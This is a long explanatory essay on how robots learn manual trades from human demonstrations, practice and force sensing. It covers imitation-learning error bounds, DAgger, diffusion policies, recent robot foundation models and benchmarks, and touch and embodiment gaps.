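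In some workplaces, people talk very little on the job. *Workplace Learning through Human-Machine Interaction in a Transient Multilingual Blue-Collar Work Environment* (Hovens, 2020) describes a metal foundry near the Dutch-German border where many workers had temporary contracts and different first languages. Newcomers had few chances to talk to anyone, and learned a lot by watching, forming guesses and seeing how the machines responded. They could evidently pick up working practices without much shared language. A model trained on text would have little to learn from in that foundry, even if it had learned a lot from the online forums of English-speaking joiners.

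Knowing what people have said is also different from coping with something they haven't. *faking versus making*, a 2026 blog post about Collins's experiment, asks whether expertise gained from a huge amount of text would apply to entirely new situations. The stapler lesson is a small example of this problem. The language model must have been trained on countless descriptions of objects resting on other objects, but it needed a failed attempt to find out which interpretation this task required.

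### Knowing what to record

A robot can learn an unstated reason through practice only if it can detect the consequences of ignoring that reason. In a simulator, it could discover why plasterers wash out their buckets only if the programmers already knew that old plaster makes a new mix set too quickly and had included that effect. On a real site, the mix would set too quickly without anyone programming it to, but the robot would have to connect this with its failure to wash the bucket the day before.

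Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. The stapler lesson appeared because the benchmark's designers wrote a check that rejected a badly placed stapler. If they had checked only for overlap, nothing would have led the system to learn more, and its measured success rate would have been higher.

People hide other relational knowledge out of self-interest. Workers who suspect that a recording will be used to replace them may volunteer as little as the laser physicists who feared for their grants. Adding cameras will not help much with this, but offering the workers better terms might.

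When workers are willing to explain, the difficulty is finding the right question, and a robot's mistakes can help. Each of the 75 knowledge failures in Fang and colleagues' experiment identifies a grasp or placement that the document got wrong. An engineer with a similar list from a plastering robot could show the failures to a plasterer and ask what the robot should have noticed. Beginners' mistakes have always prompted experts to explain in the same way.

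## Bodily movement: learning from demonstrations and from practice

A plasterer can explain why a robot's grasp was wrong, but can't teach it the feel of a trowel stroke by explaining it. Behaviour cloning doesn't need an explanation, because it trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did at each moment. Its main weakness is that errors can compound, since each movement the robot makes changes what it senses next. Suppose a robot trained on a bricklayer's work sets one brick 5 millimetres too far out. The bricklayer never did this in the recorded demonstrations, so the data contain no example of how to continue from a misplaced brick, and the robot is more likely to get the next brick wrong as well.

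### How small errors accumulate

In 2010, the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that a task takes T steps, that each step can add at most 1 to the total cost, and that the policy chooses wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert gets into. The policy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

T²ε

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil. With an error rate of 0.001 and a task of 100 steps, the limit is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the limit to 40.

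This is a worst case, but errors can build up this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which each prediction relies on the one before, so a single slip makes the later predictions wrong until another slip happens to cancel it. With a slip rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the example's formula gives about 4.7 expected wrong predictions, compared with 0.1 if slips did not affect later predictions.

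In a workshop, the harm a mistake does depends largely on how easy it is to undo. A plasterer who leaves a ridge can go over it again while the plaster is soft, but a joiner who cuts a board too short needs a new board. Ross and colleagues use u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that the extra cost is at most uTε, provided that ε is the error rate measured in the situations the policy itself gets into. If u is at most 1, the limit for the same task falls from 10 to 0.1. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the limit is no better than before.

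To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain the policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

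After enough rounds, DAgger's guarantee is close to uTε, plus a constant that does not grow with task length. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

Step 3 is awkward for manual skills. In the Mario experiment, a planning program supplied the right answers. A plasterer watching a film of a robot's trowel would have to say how hard to press without feeling the wall, which is the sort of thing people have trouble putting into words. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (Welte and Rayyes, 2025) describes a variant in which a teacher watches the robot work and takes over when it goes wrong, making the correction instead of describing it. Welte and Rayyes consider this promising, but found that researchers had rarely used it for the most delicate handling tasks. They also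 point out that a teacher correcting fine movements needs a sense of touch, which many remote controls don't provide.

Companies now use a looser version of the same idea. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), from Physical Intelligence, the developer of π0.5, describes a loop of collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to demonstrate next. Failures involved an inside-out garment and an ingredient that didn't stay in the scoop. After four days of this, a robot made by the company Almond was removing the rough edges from spacers used in its own assembly.

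### Qualifications from later theory

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the worst-case shortfall from the expert's performance doesn't have to grow with the square of the task's length. They analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the expert did. With this loss, the worst-case shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length if three conditions hold: the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one policy handles every step, and the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. If the total reward for the job is also fixed however long it takes, the worst-case shortfall doesn't depend on length at all. They also proved that asking the expert for labels, as DAgger does, can't improve on this without further assumptions about the policies under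 consideration.

These conditions are hard to meet in a trade. No network can represent a carpenter's policy exactly if the carpenter reacts to sounds that the instruments missed. Workers also vary what they do. Foster and colleagues show that when an expert's choices are partly random, error can again grow with the square of the task's length, although it need not if mistakes are easy to recover from.

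Continuous movement is also harder to copy exactly. A program that predicts chess moves can match the expert's move, but a robot that predicts the position of a hand will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a stable system, where a disturbance dies away by itself, and even when the expert is smooth and consistent.

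Their proof uses two systems that look alike in the demonstrations but need different corrections after a disturbance. The demonstrations don't show which system the robot is controlling, so a smooth, consistent policy that copies the expert well will make errors worse in one of them. In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained by ordinary behaviour cloning drifted further and further off course. Doing nothing led to larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and it eventually did better than all the trained policies.

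This is also a worst case. When Foster and colleagues trained policies for a simulated walking robot, whose movements are continuous, its performance did not get worse as the task got longer. The proof is more useful for showing what could prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning works well if the demonstrations are varied enough to include the states a slightly clumsy learner will reach. The data collectors in Jiaxing, who have to leave out unsuitable small movements, may be removing some of this variation. The result also somewhat supports the prediction, drawn from studies of apprentices, that recordings of mistakes being corrected should teach a robot more than further recordings of faultless work.

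If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of recordings can avoid exponentially growing errors in the worst case. A slow bicycle is unstable. A child can't learn to ride one just by watching, and this result suggests that the difficulty is not specific to human reactions.

### Action chunks and diffusion policies

Robot developers had already found two practical ways to reduce these errors. One is action chunking, in which the policy outputs a short sequence of movements and the robot carries them all out before the policy chooses again. With chunks of eight movements, a 100-step task involves 13 decisions instead of 100. In the simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, chunks of four or eight movements reduced the drift, partly because a stable system can settle during a chunk, while the policy isn't reacting to its own errors.

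The disadvantage is that the robot doesn't react to anything else either. At 25 movements per second, a chunk of eight movements lasts about a third of a second. This hardly matters when a robot is carrying a shirt across a table, but it is a long time when a woodworking plane catches on a knot.

The other remedy changes how the policy chooses a movement. Suppose a pot of glue stands between a worker's hand and a screwdriver. In half of the demonstrations the worker reaches 10 centimetres to the left of the pot, and in the other half 10 centimetres to the right. A policy trained to minimise the average squared error will reach straight for the pot, even though both of the worker's movements avoid it. That path is always 10 centimetres from the demonstrated one, so its average squared error is 100. Always going left would match half of the demonstrations exactly but be 20 centimetres off in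 the other half, for a higher average of 200.

Diffusion policies, which refine random movements in steps, can avoid this. During training, the computer adds random noise to a recorded movement and the network learns to remove it. Flow matching is a closely related method with simpler mathematics. Let a be a recorded chunk of movements, z a random one, and s a number between 0 and 1. The computer mixes the two:

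xₛ = (1 − s)z + sa

The network v sees the mixture, the value of s and the observation o, and learns which direction leads from the random movement to the recorded one. Its training loss is the average of

‖v(xₛ, s, o; θ) − (a − z)‖²

To choose a movement, the robot starts with a random z and follows the network's directions in small steps. The network still averages, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the current mixture. If the mixture is some way to the left of the glue pot, few of the right-hand demonstrations could have produced it, so the next direction points further left. In this way the robot chooses one side.

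Developers usually justify these methods by pointing out that people do the same job in several ways. Simchowitz and colleagues found that the methods can also help when an expert always does the job the same way. But avoiding averages can also be a disadvantage. When a cup stands between two recorded positions, the robot needs a movement between the two recorded ones. The diffusion policy that He and colleagues trained on 30 cup positions repeated one of its recordings instead.

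The refinement also takes time. 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the robotics company Manifold AI cut the refinement steps for movements from 16 to one or two. Together with other changes, this reduced the time to compute a chunk from about a second to under 40 milliseconds.

### Near-perfect performance at a few tasks

Developers have used methods of this kind to train robots to do some simple jobs very reliably. In April 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced a model called GEN-1. The company first trained it on more than half a million hours of data, equal to about 250 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. All of this data came from people wearing inexpensive recording devices during everyday and industrial activities, and none came from robots. Generalist then used about an hour of robot data for each task.

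| Task | Without earlier training | GEN-0, the previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The column without earlier training shows how little a robot learned from the task data alone. Most of the improvement came from recordings of other people doing other things. The people who demonstrated box folding supplied only a tiny part of the data, so it is hard to say whose skill GEN-1 acquired.

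Generalist also filmed its robot folding more than 200 boxes in a row, folding 86 T-shirts and packing over 1,800 blocks, all without human intervention. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would fold 200 boxes without a failure only about 13% of the time, so the films suggest that the real rate was at least as high as the table shows, unless the company picked its luckiest runs. But a robot that folded a box every 12 seconds and failed 1% of the time would still need help about three times an hour. Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried, and that some jobs would need a higher rate.

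GEN-1 also recovered from some mishaps. When a washer slipped in its gripper as it sorted car parts, GEN-1 might put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to get a better hold, or use its other hand. Generalist says these recoveries were well outside the training data. They are relevant to the test of whether a machine notices and repairs its own errors, but the company gives examples and no success rate.

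### Learning from a single demonstration

Later in 2026, researchers reduced the amount of task-specific data much further. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August, describes a model with a 30-second memory. A person records one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, usually with a pair of handheld grippers, and places it in that memory. The robot then attempts the task without any change to the network's weights. Its average success rate was 59% across ten short tasks, including opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet.

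When Generalist instead made ten small adjustments to the weights, using five minutes of data or about 50 demonstrations per task, the average rose to 83%. The adjustments changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist describes learning from so little data as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

This description fits the numbers well. A few seconds of film can't contain everything a robot needs to know about opening jars, so the demonstration must partly select from skills the model already has. The model can also depart from what it was shown. After five minutes of demonstrations in which people swept a block into a bowl with a brush, it did the same with a banana. With a dustpan, it scooped the block up and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in the earlier training data and found no close match, but the search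 could have missed similar movements that the descriptions didn't mention.

In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn tasks from a video of a person, without any record of what a robot should do. The system first finds the part of the video that matches the robot's current progress. It then predicts what the robot's cameras should see next if the job goes well, and chooses movements that would produce that view. On tasks that required skills absent from its training data, the robot averaged 62% after a single video. Learning a task took 29 seconds on average.

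The best rival method that also used a single video averaged 19%, and the best model given only a written instruction averaged 17%. Another model reached 56% after training on 50 remote-controlled demonstrations of each task, which took more than four hours per task, but that training damaged its older skills. HOST avoided this problem because its weights stayed the same. Like GEN-1.5, it relied on a lot of earlier experience: 193,462 recorded robot movements covering 229 tasks, and 5,847 videos of people paired with robots doing the same thing.

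An experienced worker can also pick up a small job after seeing it once. A joiner who watches someone fit an unfamiliar hinge may need no further help, because they already know how to hold a chisel and drive a screw. Someone without those skills would learn much less from the same demonstration. These results are therefore evidence that robots can reuse skills, but they don't show that a robot could learn a trade from a few videos.

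### A broader test

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests robots on a much wider range of tasks, 42 in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks fall into five groups. For most of them, developers could train their policies on 100 demonstrations per task. For comparison, three expert operators controlled the simulated robot through virtual-reality equipment. The table gives the success rates from July 2026, with the best of 30 policies in each group.

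| What the tasks tested | Best policy | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation: the same task with different objects, lighting and clutter | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision: for example, putting tubes into narrow holes | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long tasks: for example, sorting several objects | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory: for example, matching an object that has gone out of sight | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| New instructions that call for familiar skills | 1.7% | 79.8% |
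| Average across the groups | 8.8% | 76.0% |

On the real robots, people succeeded every time, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts. On one of the three robots, it stacked bowls in six out of ten attempts but never plugged in a charger. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate on any single task precisely, but the overall difference between people and policies is far too large to be due to chance.

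The human scores also come from people operating robots, not using their own hands. In the simulation, operators who each had over 1,000 hours of practice with the equipment failed more than a third of the precision tasks. A policy could therefore equal the human score in the table and still fall well short of a craftsman's skill.

Policies improved quickly after July. The Chinese news report *星动纪元VPP2获RoboDojo榜首* (高, 2026) gives a leading success rate of 32.26% in early October, for a model trained only on the standard RoboDojo data. By the start of December, 环球网 had reported 36.05% for a model from Manifold AI, about four times the best July result but less than half the human average. The model did best on the memory tasks, succeeding 62.22% of the time. It too can use a single human demonstration without changing its weights.

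### Why the results differ so much

GEN-1's 99% and RoboDojo's 36% are compatible, but the amount of data per task does not explain the difference. The RoboDojo simulation data total 20.66 hours across 35 sets of demonstrations, or about 35 minutes each, which is not much less than the hour Generalist used.

Changes to the scene explain part of it. The policy that came first in July scored 22 out of 100 on the generalisation tasks when the scenes resembled those in the demonstrations, but only 1.6 when the organisers changed the background, lighting and objects and added up to 25 pieces of clutter. These scores include credit for finishing part of a task, so the rates of complete success were lower. A robot that folds one kind of box at a fixed workbench doesn't face such changes to its scene.

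But a score of 22 in familiar scenes is still very low, so clutter can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks also matters. Generalist reported on jobs that its robot did well, while the RoboDojo organisers looked for tasks that would expose weaknesses, including some with no training demonstrations. Generalist also let its model improve through experience, which the company credits with some of the gains in speed and reliability. The two sets of figures describe different models, so they can't show how GEN-1 would do amid RoboDojo's clutter.

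How discouraging this is for a manufacturer depends on the job. Someone who packs phones all day works in conditions rather like Generalist's, while a joiner who repairs windows in a different house every morning faces conditions more like RoboDojo's, though the houses vary more. GEN-1 comes close to passing the first test of capture, which is to match the worker in the recorded conditions. The second test is to cope with the same variation as the worker, and RoboDojo shows that robots are improving fast at this but are still well behind people.

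### Learning from practice

Behaviour cloning has another limitation that more demonstrations won't remove. It trains the policy to do exactly what the demonstrators did, including their hesitations. People who control robots remotely tend to move slowly because of delays, poor visibility and the lack of touch feedback, so a policy that copied them perfectly would be slow too.

Reinforcement learning can overcome this. The robot tries the task repeatedly, and training makes the actions that led to better results more likely. Reinforcement learning alone can take an enormous number of attempts, and a robot that moves at random may break something. Developers therefore usually train the robot by imitation until some of its attempts succeed, then use practice to improve on them.

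Physical Intelligence combined demonstrations with practice to train π*0.6, a model it announced in November 2025. The robot started from demonstrations and then worked by itself, with a person taking over when it went wrong. The company trained the model on these corrections and on the robot's own successes and failures. A second network learned to estimate how many more steps the job would take from any given point. If it estimated 200 more steps, and 50 steps later estimated another 120, the robot was on course to finish 30 steps earlier than first estimated, so the actions in between had probably been good. The company labelled actions as better or worse on this basis and trained the policy on both kinds. When the robot went to work, the policy received the "better" label as an input so that it would produce the better kind of action.

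The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest, the full method more than doubled the number of jobs the robot completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. GEN-1 later also combined imitation with practice. It folded a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for its predecessor on the same boxes, and Generalist says it can become faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

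Practice can also remove things a worker did for good reason. Suppose a barista wipes the steam wand after every drink, but the people scoring the robot look only at the coffee. Wiping takes time and doesn't improve the score, so practice may gradually remove it. The plasterer's habit of cleaning the bucket is at risk in the same way, because old plaster affects the next mix and not the present wall. A policy that only copied the workers would probably have kept both habits, even without information about what they were for.

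### When nobody can demonstrate the task

*Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) addresses how to train a robot to do a job that people can't get it to do even by remote control. The three tasks were carrying a plate with eight small tomatoes on it, passing a marker pen from one gripper to the other and standing it on its end, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robotic hand. Skilled operators succeeded at most once in ten attempts at each.

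The operators could still say what went wrong, for example that the plate tilted too far or the grip shifted too suddenly. Song and colleagues had an AI coding agent write a program that blocks or softens commands likely to cause such failures. The agent starts from a description of the task and revises its program after examining recordings of the attempts.

With the marker pen, the first version made the robot so sluggish that it got in the operators' way. After the agent relaxed the limits, operators stood the pen upright in nine of the next ten attempts, but it fell over when the gripper let go. The agent then added a separate stage in which the gripper holds still, opens and moves straight up. After such revisions, operators succeeded in 70% to 90% of attempts at the three tasks. Song and colleagues trained policies on this data and kept the same safeguards while the robot worked. The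 policies succeeded 70% of the time with the tomatoes and 60% with the pen and the wine. Training on failed attempts as well as successes gave better results than training on successes alone.

This method is still imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but the policies imitate movements produced jointly by an operator's commands and a program's corrections. No single person ever performed those movements. The operators could tell more than they could do, which reverses Polanyi's slogan. But the title is a slight overstatement. Most people can carry a plate of tomatoes across a room, and the operators had trouble only because they had to use a robot's arms and couldn't feel the plate. Some of the knowledge that the program supplied therefore replaced skill that the equipment had taken away.

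Language models can also learn from practice, though what they learn may be closer to written notes than to manual skill. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a test in which a language model controls a simulated humanoid. The model gets five practice attempts at each task and may keep only the notes and code it has written, which it then uses in ten new scenes. *登顶 RoboDojo-Agent*, an October report from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes a separate leaderboard, RoboDojo, on which a Manifold AI system scored 46.58 and OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 28.97. The Manifold AI system is presented as a step towards robots that improve themselves.

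General-purpose language models have since become serious competitors to specialised robot policies. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (November 2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, ranks language models first and second in the company's index. Across five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeded in at least four attempts out of five rose from a quarter in August 2026 to 43% in November. The leading model's odds of success on precision tasks rose 21-fold over the same three months, after a year without measurable progress. If this continues, arguments about what robots can't do will quickly become outdated. The language models' results also mean that copying recorded movements is no longer the only promising way for a machine to acquire physical skill.

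### The worker's knowledge or the robot's own

If a robot folds boxes nearly three times as fast as its predecessor after practising, some of its skill clearly did not come from the people who demonstrated the task. Apprentices also gain skill through practice. A young plasterer copies the master's grip and stroke, then spends years adjusting them to a different height, reach and strength. The apprentice may end up faster than the master, and we would still say that the master had passed on the trade. Likewise, the robot's improvement does not show that it discovered its own way of folding boxes and used the workers' knowledge merely as a starting point.

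GEN-1 can also be compared with an apprentice despite its general experience, because apprentices start with a lot of it too. An 18-year-old has spent roughly 100,000 waking hours using a human body before learning to plaster. GEN-1 had about five times as many hours of data, but they came from thousands of other people's activities. Apprentices gained their hours in the same body they plaster with, which may be why people need so much less of other people's experience.

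Dreyfus's views suggested that a robot would learn more from practising with its own body than from watching more films of someone else's. The improvements in π*0.6 and GEN-1 fit that prediction but don't confirm it. Generalist enlarged its dataset and changed its training methods at the same time, so the published results don't show how much practice contributed. The results fit Collins's view of somatic knowledge equally well, since he did not require machines to acquire it the way workers do.

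The comparison with an apprentice is weakest in how results are judged. If an apprentice gets faster but leaves faint ripples, the master will object, and the apprentice gradually learns to see the ripples too. In π*0.6, people judge whether an attempt succeeded, and the training also favors finishing quickly. If those people overlook the ripples, practice does not train the robot to avoid them, and the robot may become very good at producing walls that the original plasterer would have redone.

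An experiment could show how much of the worker's skill a robot keeps after practising. Researchers could train one group of robots on a master plasterer's demonstrations and another on a beginner's, then let both groups practise for the same time with the same scoring. Other master plasterers could judge the walls without knowing which robots had plastered them. If the walls were equally good, practice would have made the master's skill unnecessary for that job. If the master-trained robots still made better walls, they must have learned something from the demonstrations that the scoring didn't measure and the other robots hadn't found through practice.

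## Touch, force and the differences between human and robot hands

Before comparing robots trained by a master plasterer with robots trained by a beginner, researchers would have to record what the master does differently. Much of the difference may lie in how hard the master presses, which video barely shows. Plasterers also notice the drag of the trowel and the sound it makes as the coat stiffens. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can't properly record vibrations faster than 15 a second, far below the rate of around 250 a second to which human skin is most sensitive. Engineers need another instrument, such as a microphone fixed to the handle, to record the vibration of a carpenter's plane.

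### Why the path of a tool is not enough

Engineers often program a robot arm to behave like a spring when it touches things. The controller pulls the hand towards a target position, and if something is in the way, the hand presses against it with a force

F = kx

where x is the distance between the hand and its target, and k is the stiffness. At 10,000 newtons per metre, every millimetre adds 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. To press a trowel against a wall with 20 newtons, the robot aims for a point 2 millimetres behind the surface. If the wall bulges by 1 millimetre there, the force rises to 30 newtons. If the wall has a 2-millimetre hollow, the trowel only just touches it.

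A recording of the trowel's path doesn't include that target, because a gentle stroke and a firm one can follow practically the same path. On a wall with a stiffness of a million newtons per metre, pressing 10 newtons harder moves the surface by a hundredth of a millimetre, so a robot that reproduced the path perfectly might not press at all.

Making the arm softer reduces the extra force from bulges but causes other problems. At 500 newtons per metre, a 1-millimetre bulge adds only half a newton. But the robot has to aim 40 millimetres behind the wall's surface to press with 20 newtons, and if the trowel slips off a corner, the arm will lunge towards that point. People deal with this by tensing or relaxing their muscles to suit the job. Tsuji and colleagues describe people as "adaptively good but not inherently precise" at tasks involving contact. A plasterer doesn't need to know where the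 wall is to the nearest millimetre, because the arm gives way by a suitable amount.

### A grinder's skill as a formula

Engineers measured this kind of adjustment long before they trained large neural networks. In 1988, Asada and Asari, in *The direct teaching of tool manipulation skills via the impedance identification*, presented a way to teach a robot how a skilled worker holds a tool. Impedance is the relation between the force on something and its resulting movement. A common formula for it is

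F = Kx + Bv + Ma

where x is how far the tool has moved from its resting position, v is its velocity and a its acceleration. K is the stiffness, B is the damping, which resists fast movement, and M is the inertia. Someone who holds a grinder with a high B and a low K will resist a sudden jolt but yield to a steady push.

The journal version of the work, *The Identification of Tool Suspension Impedance via the Measurement of Expert Motions*, describes the procedure. A skilled worker did the job while instruments measured the force the worker exerted and the displacement of the tool. Asada and Asari then fitted a curve to the data to find the worker's control law, the rule relating force to displacement. For a simple grinding robot, they identified the impedance with which an expert held the tool and programmed the robot's controller to follow it.

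For example, if steady pushes of 5, 10 and 15 newtons moved the expert's grinder by 1, 2 and 3 millimetres, the stiffness would be 5,000 newtons per metre. A robot with that stiffness would respond to a rough patch somewhat as the expert's arms would, even if the patch was in a new place. Replaying the expert's path would be less useful because it would only suit the original piece of metal.

It is also a rare case of engineers putting a bodily skill into a form people can read. In *Teaching Human Motion/Force Skills to Robots*, Liu and Asada (1995) explain that they and others turned to measurement because a worker's description of a skill could give a programmer only qualitative guidelines. "Hold it firmly but not too firmly" doesn't supply a value for K. The number would still be of little use to an apprentice, since nobody can set their wrists to 5,000 newtons per metre on request. A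 formula for how the hands respond to a bump also doesn't cover when to stop grinding, or which burr to leave because another part will hide it.

### Peg-in-hole assembly and muscle sensors

Putting a peg into a close-fitting hole is a standard test of skill in controlling force. The hand hides the hole, so people feel for the edge and then straighten the peg as it goes in. If a robot with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre is half a millimetre too far to one side, it pushes the peg against the wall of the hole with 5 newtons, and friction may jam the peg. The right amount of force depends on the material, the angle of the parts and the clearance between them.

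*Human Skill Capturing and Modelling using Wearable Devices*, Zhao's 2017 doctoral thesis at Loughborough University, examines how six people put a peg into a hole and took it out. A force and torque sensor measured the pushing and twisting, while cameras and motion sensors on the arm tracked the movement. Zhao used both kinds of tracking because the cameras sometimes lost sight of their markers. The analysis divided the task into four stages: approaching the hole, inserting the peg, taking it out and relaxing.

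Zhao used a hidden Markov model, which treats the stage as something the instruments can't observe directly. Each stage has its own typical forces and movements, and a probability of leading to each of the others. A computer can work out from a series of readings which stage the person has probably reached. Zhao first fitted models to individual people and then looked for one that held across them, which is a way of separating the skill from one person's habits. In the thesis, Zhao used the models to generate new movements but left tests on physical robots for later.

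A force sensor under the workpiece works in a laboratory but is awkward in a busy workshop, so Zhao also trained a model to estimate force from the electrical activity of the forearm muscles, measured by electrodes on the skin. Zhao applied this approach to winding drum beaters in a second case study, and designed a device to measure the tension for comparison.

Muscle signals can also show when a person stiffens their hand in advance. A person expecting a tool to kick may tense the muscles on both sides of the wrist. These pull against each other, so the hand becomes stiffer without moving or pressing harder. Neither a film nor a force reading would show this until the tool kicked. Zhao's list of future work also included learning this adjustment of stiffness from muscle signals.

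### Other ways to record force

An engineer can also put the sensor in the tool. A force sensor between the blade and handle of a trowel would record how hard the plasterer pressed, and would barely change the stroke if it was light enough. Tsuji and colleagues mention a new handheld device of this general kind, which records force without a robot. But each trade would need its own instrumented tools, and the trowel's sensor would not record the force of a thumb smoothing a corner.

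Tactile skins, which are soft sheets of sensors for fingers or gloves, can record where pressure falls and whether an object has started to slip. A single force reading for the whole hand can't show either. Tsuji and colleagues attribute the skins' limited use to problems with durability, sensitivity and fitting them into existing robots. The plasterer's trowel would quickly wear out a delicate skin.

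Bilateral control lets a remote operator feel what the robot feels. The operator moves a leader arm, and a follower arm does the job. If p is the position of each arm and f is the force on it, from the operator's hand at one end and from the work at the other, the controller tries to maintain two conditions:

p(leader) = p(follower)

f(leader) + f(follower) = 0

The second condition means that when the wall pushes on the follower with 20 newtons, the operator has to push the leader with 20 newtons to hold it in place. Using two arms also keeps the operator's force separate from the wall's, which is difficult when a teacher moves the robot by hand. The disadvantages are that there is a second arm to pay for and that the arms tend to shake if there is much delay between them.

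Ordinary teleoperation may capture more force than it appears to. If the operator moves the leader 2 millimetres past the point where the follower meets the wall, the follower presses harder. The recorded action preserves that extra 2 millimetres, and with it some of the force, if the engineer records the leader's position rather than the follower's actual position.

### Experiments with and without force

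This difference can decide whether a robot succeeds at all. In *DexForce* (2025), Claire Chen and colleagues at Stanford University moved a robot hand's fingers through six tasks by hand while sensors measured the contact forces. They then worked backwards from the spring formula to find the target that would reproduce each force:

target = recorded position + f/k

For example, to press with 2 newtons through a finger with a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre, the robot should aim 5 millimetres past the point of contact. Policies trained on these corrected targets succeeded in 76% of attempts on average, but those trained on the recorded positions almost never succeeded. Both sets of policies learned from the same demonstrations, which is strong evidence that the path alone doesn't specify a contact task.

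Chen and colleagues also tested whether the policy needed force readings while it worked. The readings never made performance worse, and they helped most with tasks that required precision and coordination, such as opening an earphone case and unscrewing a nut. For easier tasks, using force data to shape the training targets was often enough, so a robot may need the data to learn a movement but not to carry it out, at least while the objects stay much the same.

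*ForceVLA* (2025), by Yu, Liu and colleagues, added force and torque readings from a robot arm to the inputs of π0, a large vision-language-action model, along with a new network component to combine them with the images. Across five contact tasks, average success was 23.2 percentage points higher than for the comparison models based on π0, and success at inserting a plug reached 80%. Because the network changed as well as its inputs, the improvement can't all be credited to the force readings.

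Neither experiment involved a skilled trade, but they support the worry that the cheapest recordings, from head-mounted cameras, leave out information the robot needs. A robot trained mostly on such video might learn where to place a cobbler's awl but still have to learn how hard to push it.

### Which robot movement counts as the same?

Even if a cobbler wore perfect sensors, the robot would not have the cobbler's hand, so an engineer would have to decide which of the robot's movements count as copying. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem, and they call the differences in shape, strength and sensing that cause it the embodiment gap.

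A person tightening a screw rolls the screwdriver between thumb and fingers, lets go, turns the hand back and repeats. A robot with a similar hand could copy the angle of every joint. If its fingers are longer than the person's, the same angles will put the fingertips in the wrong place, so the engineer might match the fingertip positions instead. A two-fingered gripper can't do either. But if its wrist can turn all the way round, it can drive the screw in one continuous movement, which the person could not do. This movement looks quite different but has the same effect on the screw.

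The usual solution is to choose a measure of difference and have a computer find the robot movement that makes it as small as possible. For fingertips, the computer would look for the joint angles q that minimise

Σⱼ ‖s·hⱼ − rⱼ(q)‖²

where hⱼ is the position of the person's j-th fingertip relative to the palm, rⱼ(q) is the robot's, and s adjusts for the size of the hand. This calculation is simple compared with choosing what to measure. As with two golf swings, whether two turns of a screwdriver count as the same depends on the purpose, and the recording doesn't settle that for the engineer.

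People make this translation easily when they learn from each other. An apprentice watches a master from across the bench and works out what to do with their own hands, which may be smaller. Tsuji and colleagues call this third-person imitation and list several things that make it hard for robots. The robot has to turn a view of someone else's arm into a plan for its own, although the two arms look different and the camera doesn't show the task from the robot's viewpoint.

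The person can also adapt to the robot. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, had 15 people demonstrate two tasks with a handheld gripper that warned them when a movement was impossible for the robot. To judge this, they first recorded the robot following random paths and trained two networks on the results. One estimates which command would take the robot from one position to the next. The other predicts where that command would really take it. If a demonstrator moves the gripper to a certain point and the second network predicts that the robot would end up somewhere else, the movement is probably not feasible. For each direction of movement or rotation, the score is

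exp(−d/σ)

where d is the distance between the two points and σ sets how strict the score is. With σ at 2 millimetres, a perfect match scores 1 and a 2-millimetre discrepancy scores 0.37. The handle vibrated when the person moved too fast or held the gripper at an impossible angle, and a coloured display afterwards showed which parts of the movement to change. Training also gave less weight to movements with low scores. Performance was more than 3.2 times as high as without the feedback.

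That is a large gain, but it comes from people moving more like robots. This may do no harm when the task is pouring a liquid. However, a plasterer who flicks the trowel at the end of a stroke to avoid leaving a ridge might stop flicking it when the handle buzzes, and the robot would then learn a stroke that leaves ridges. Before removing such a movement, an engineer should find out whether it serves a purpose.

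### Folding shirts on unfamiliar arms

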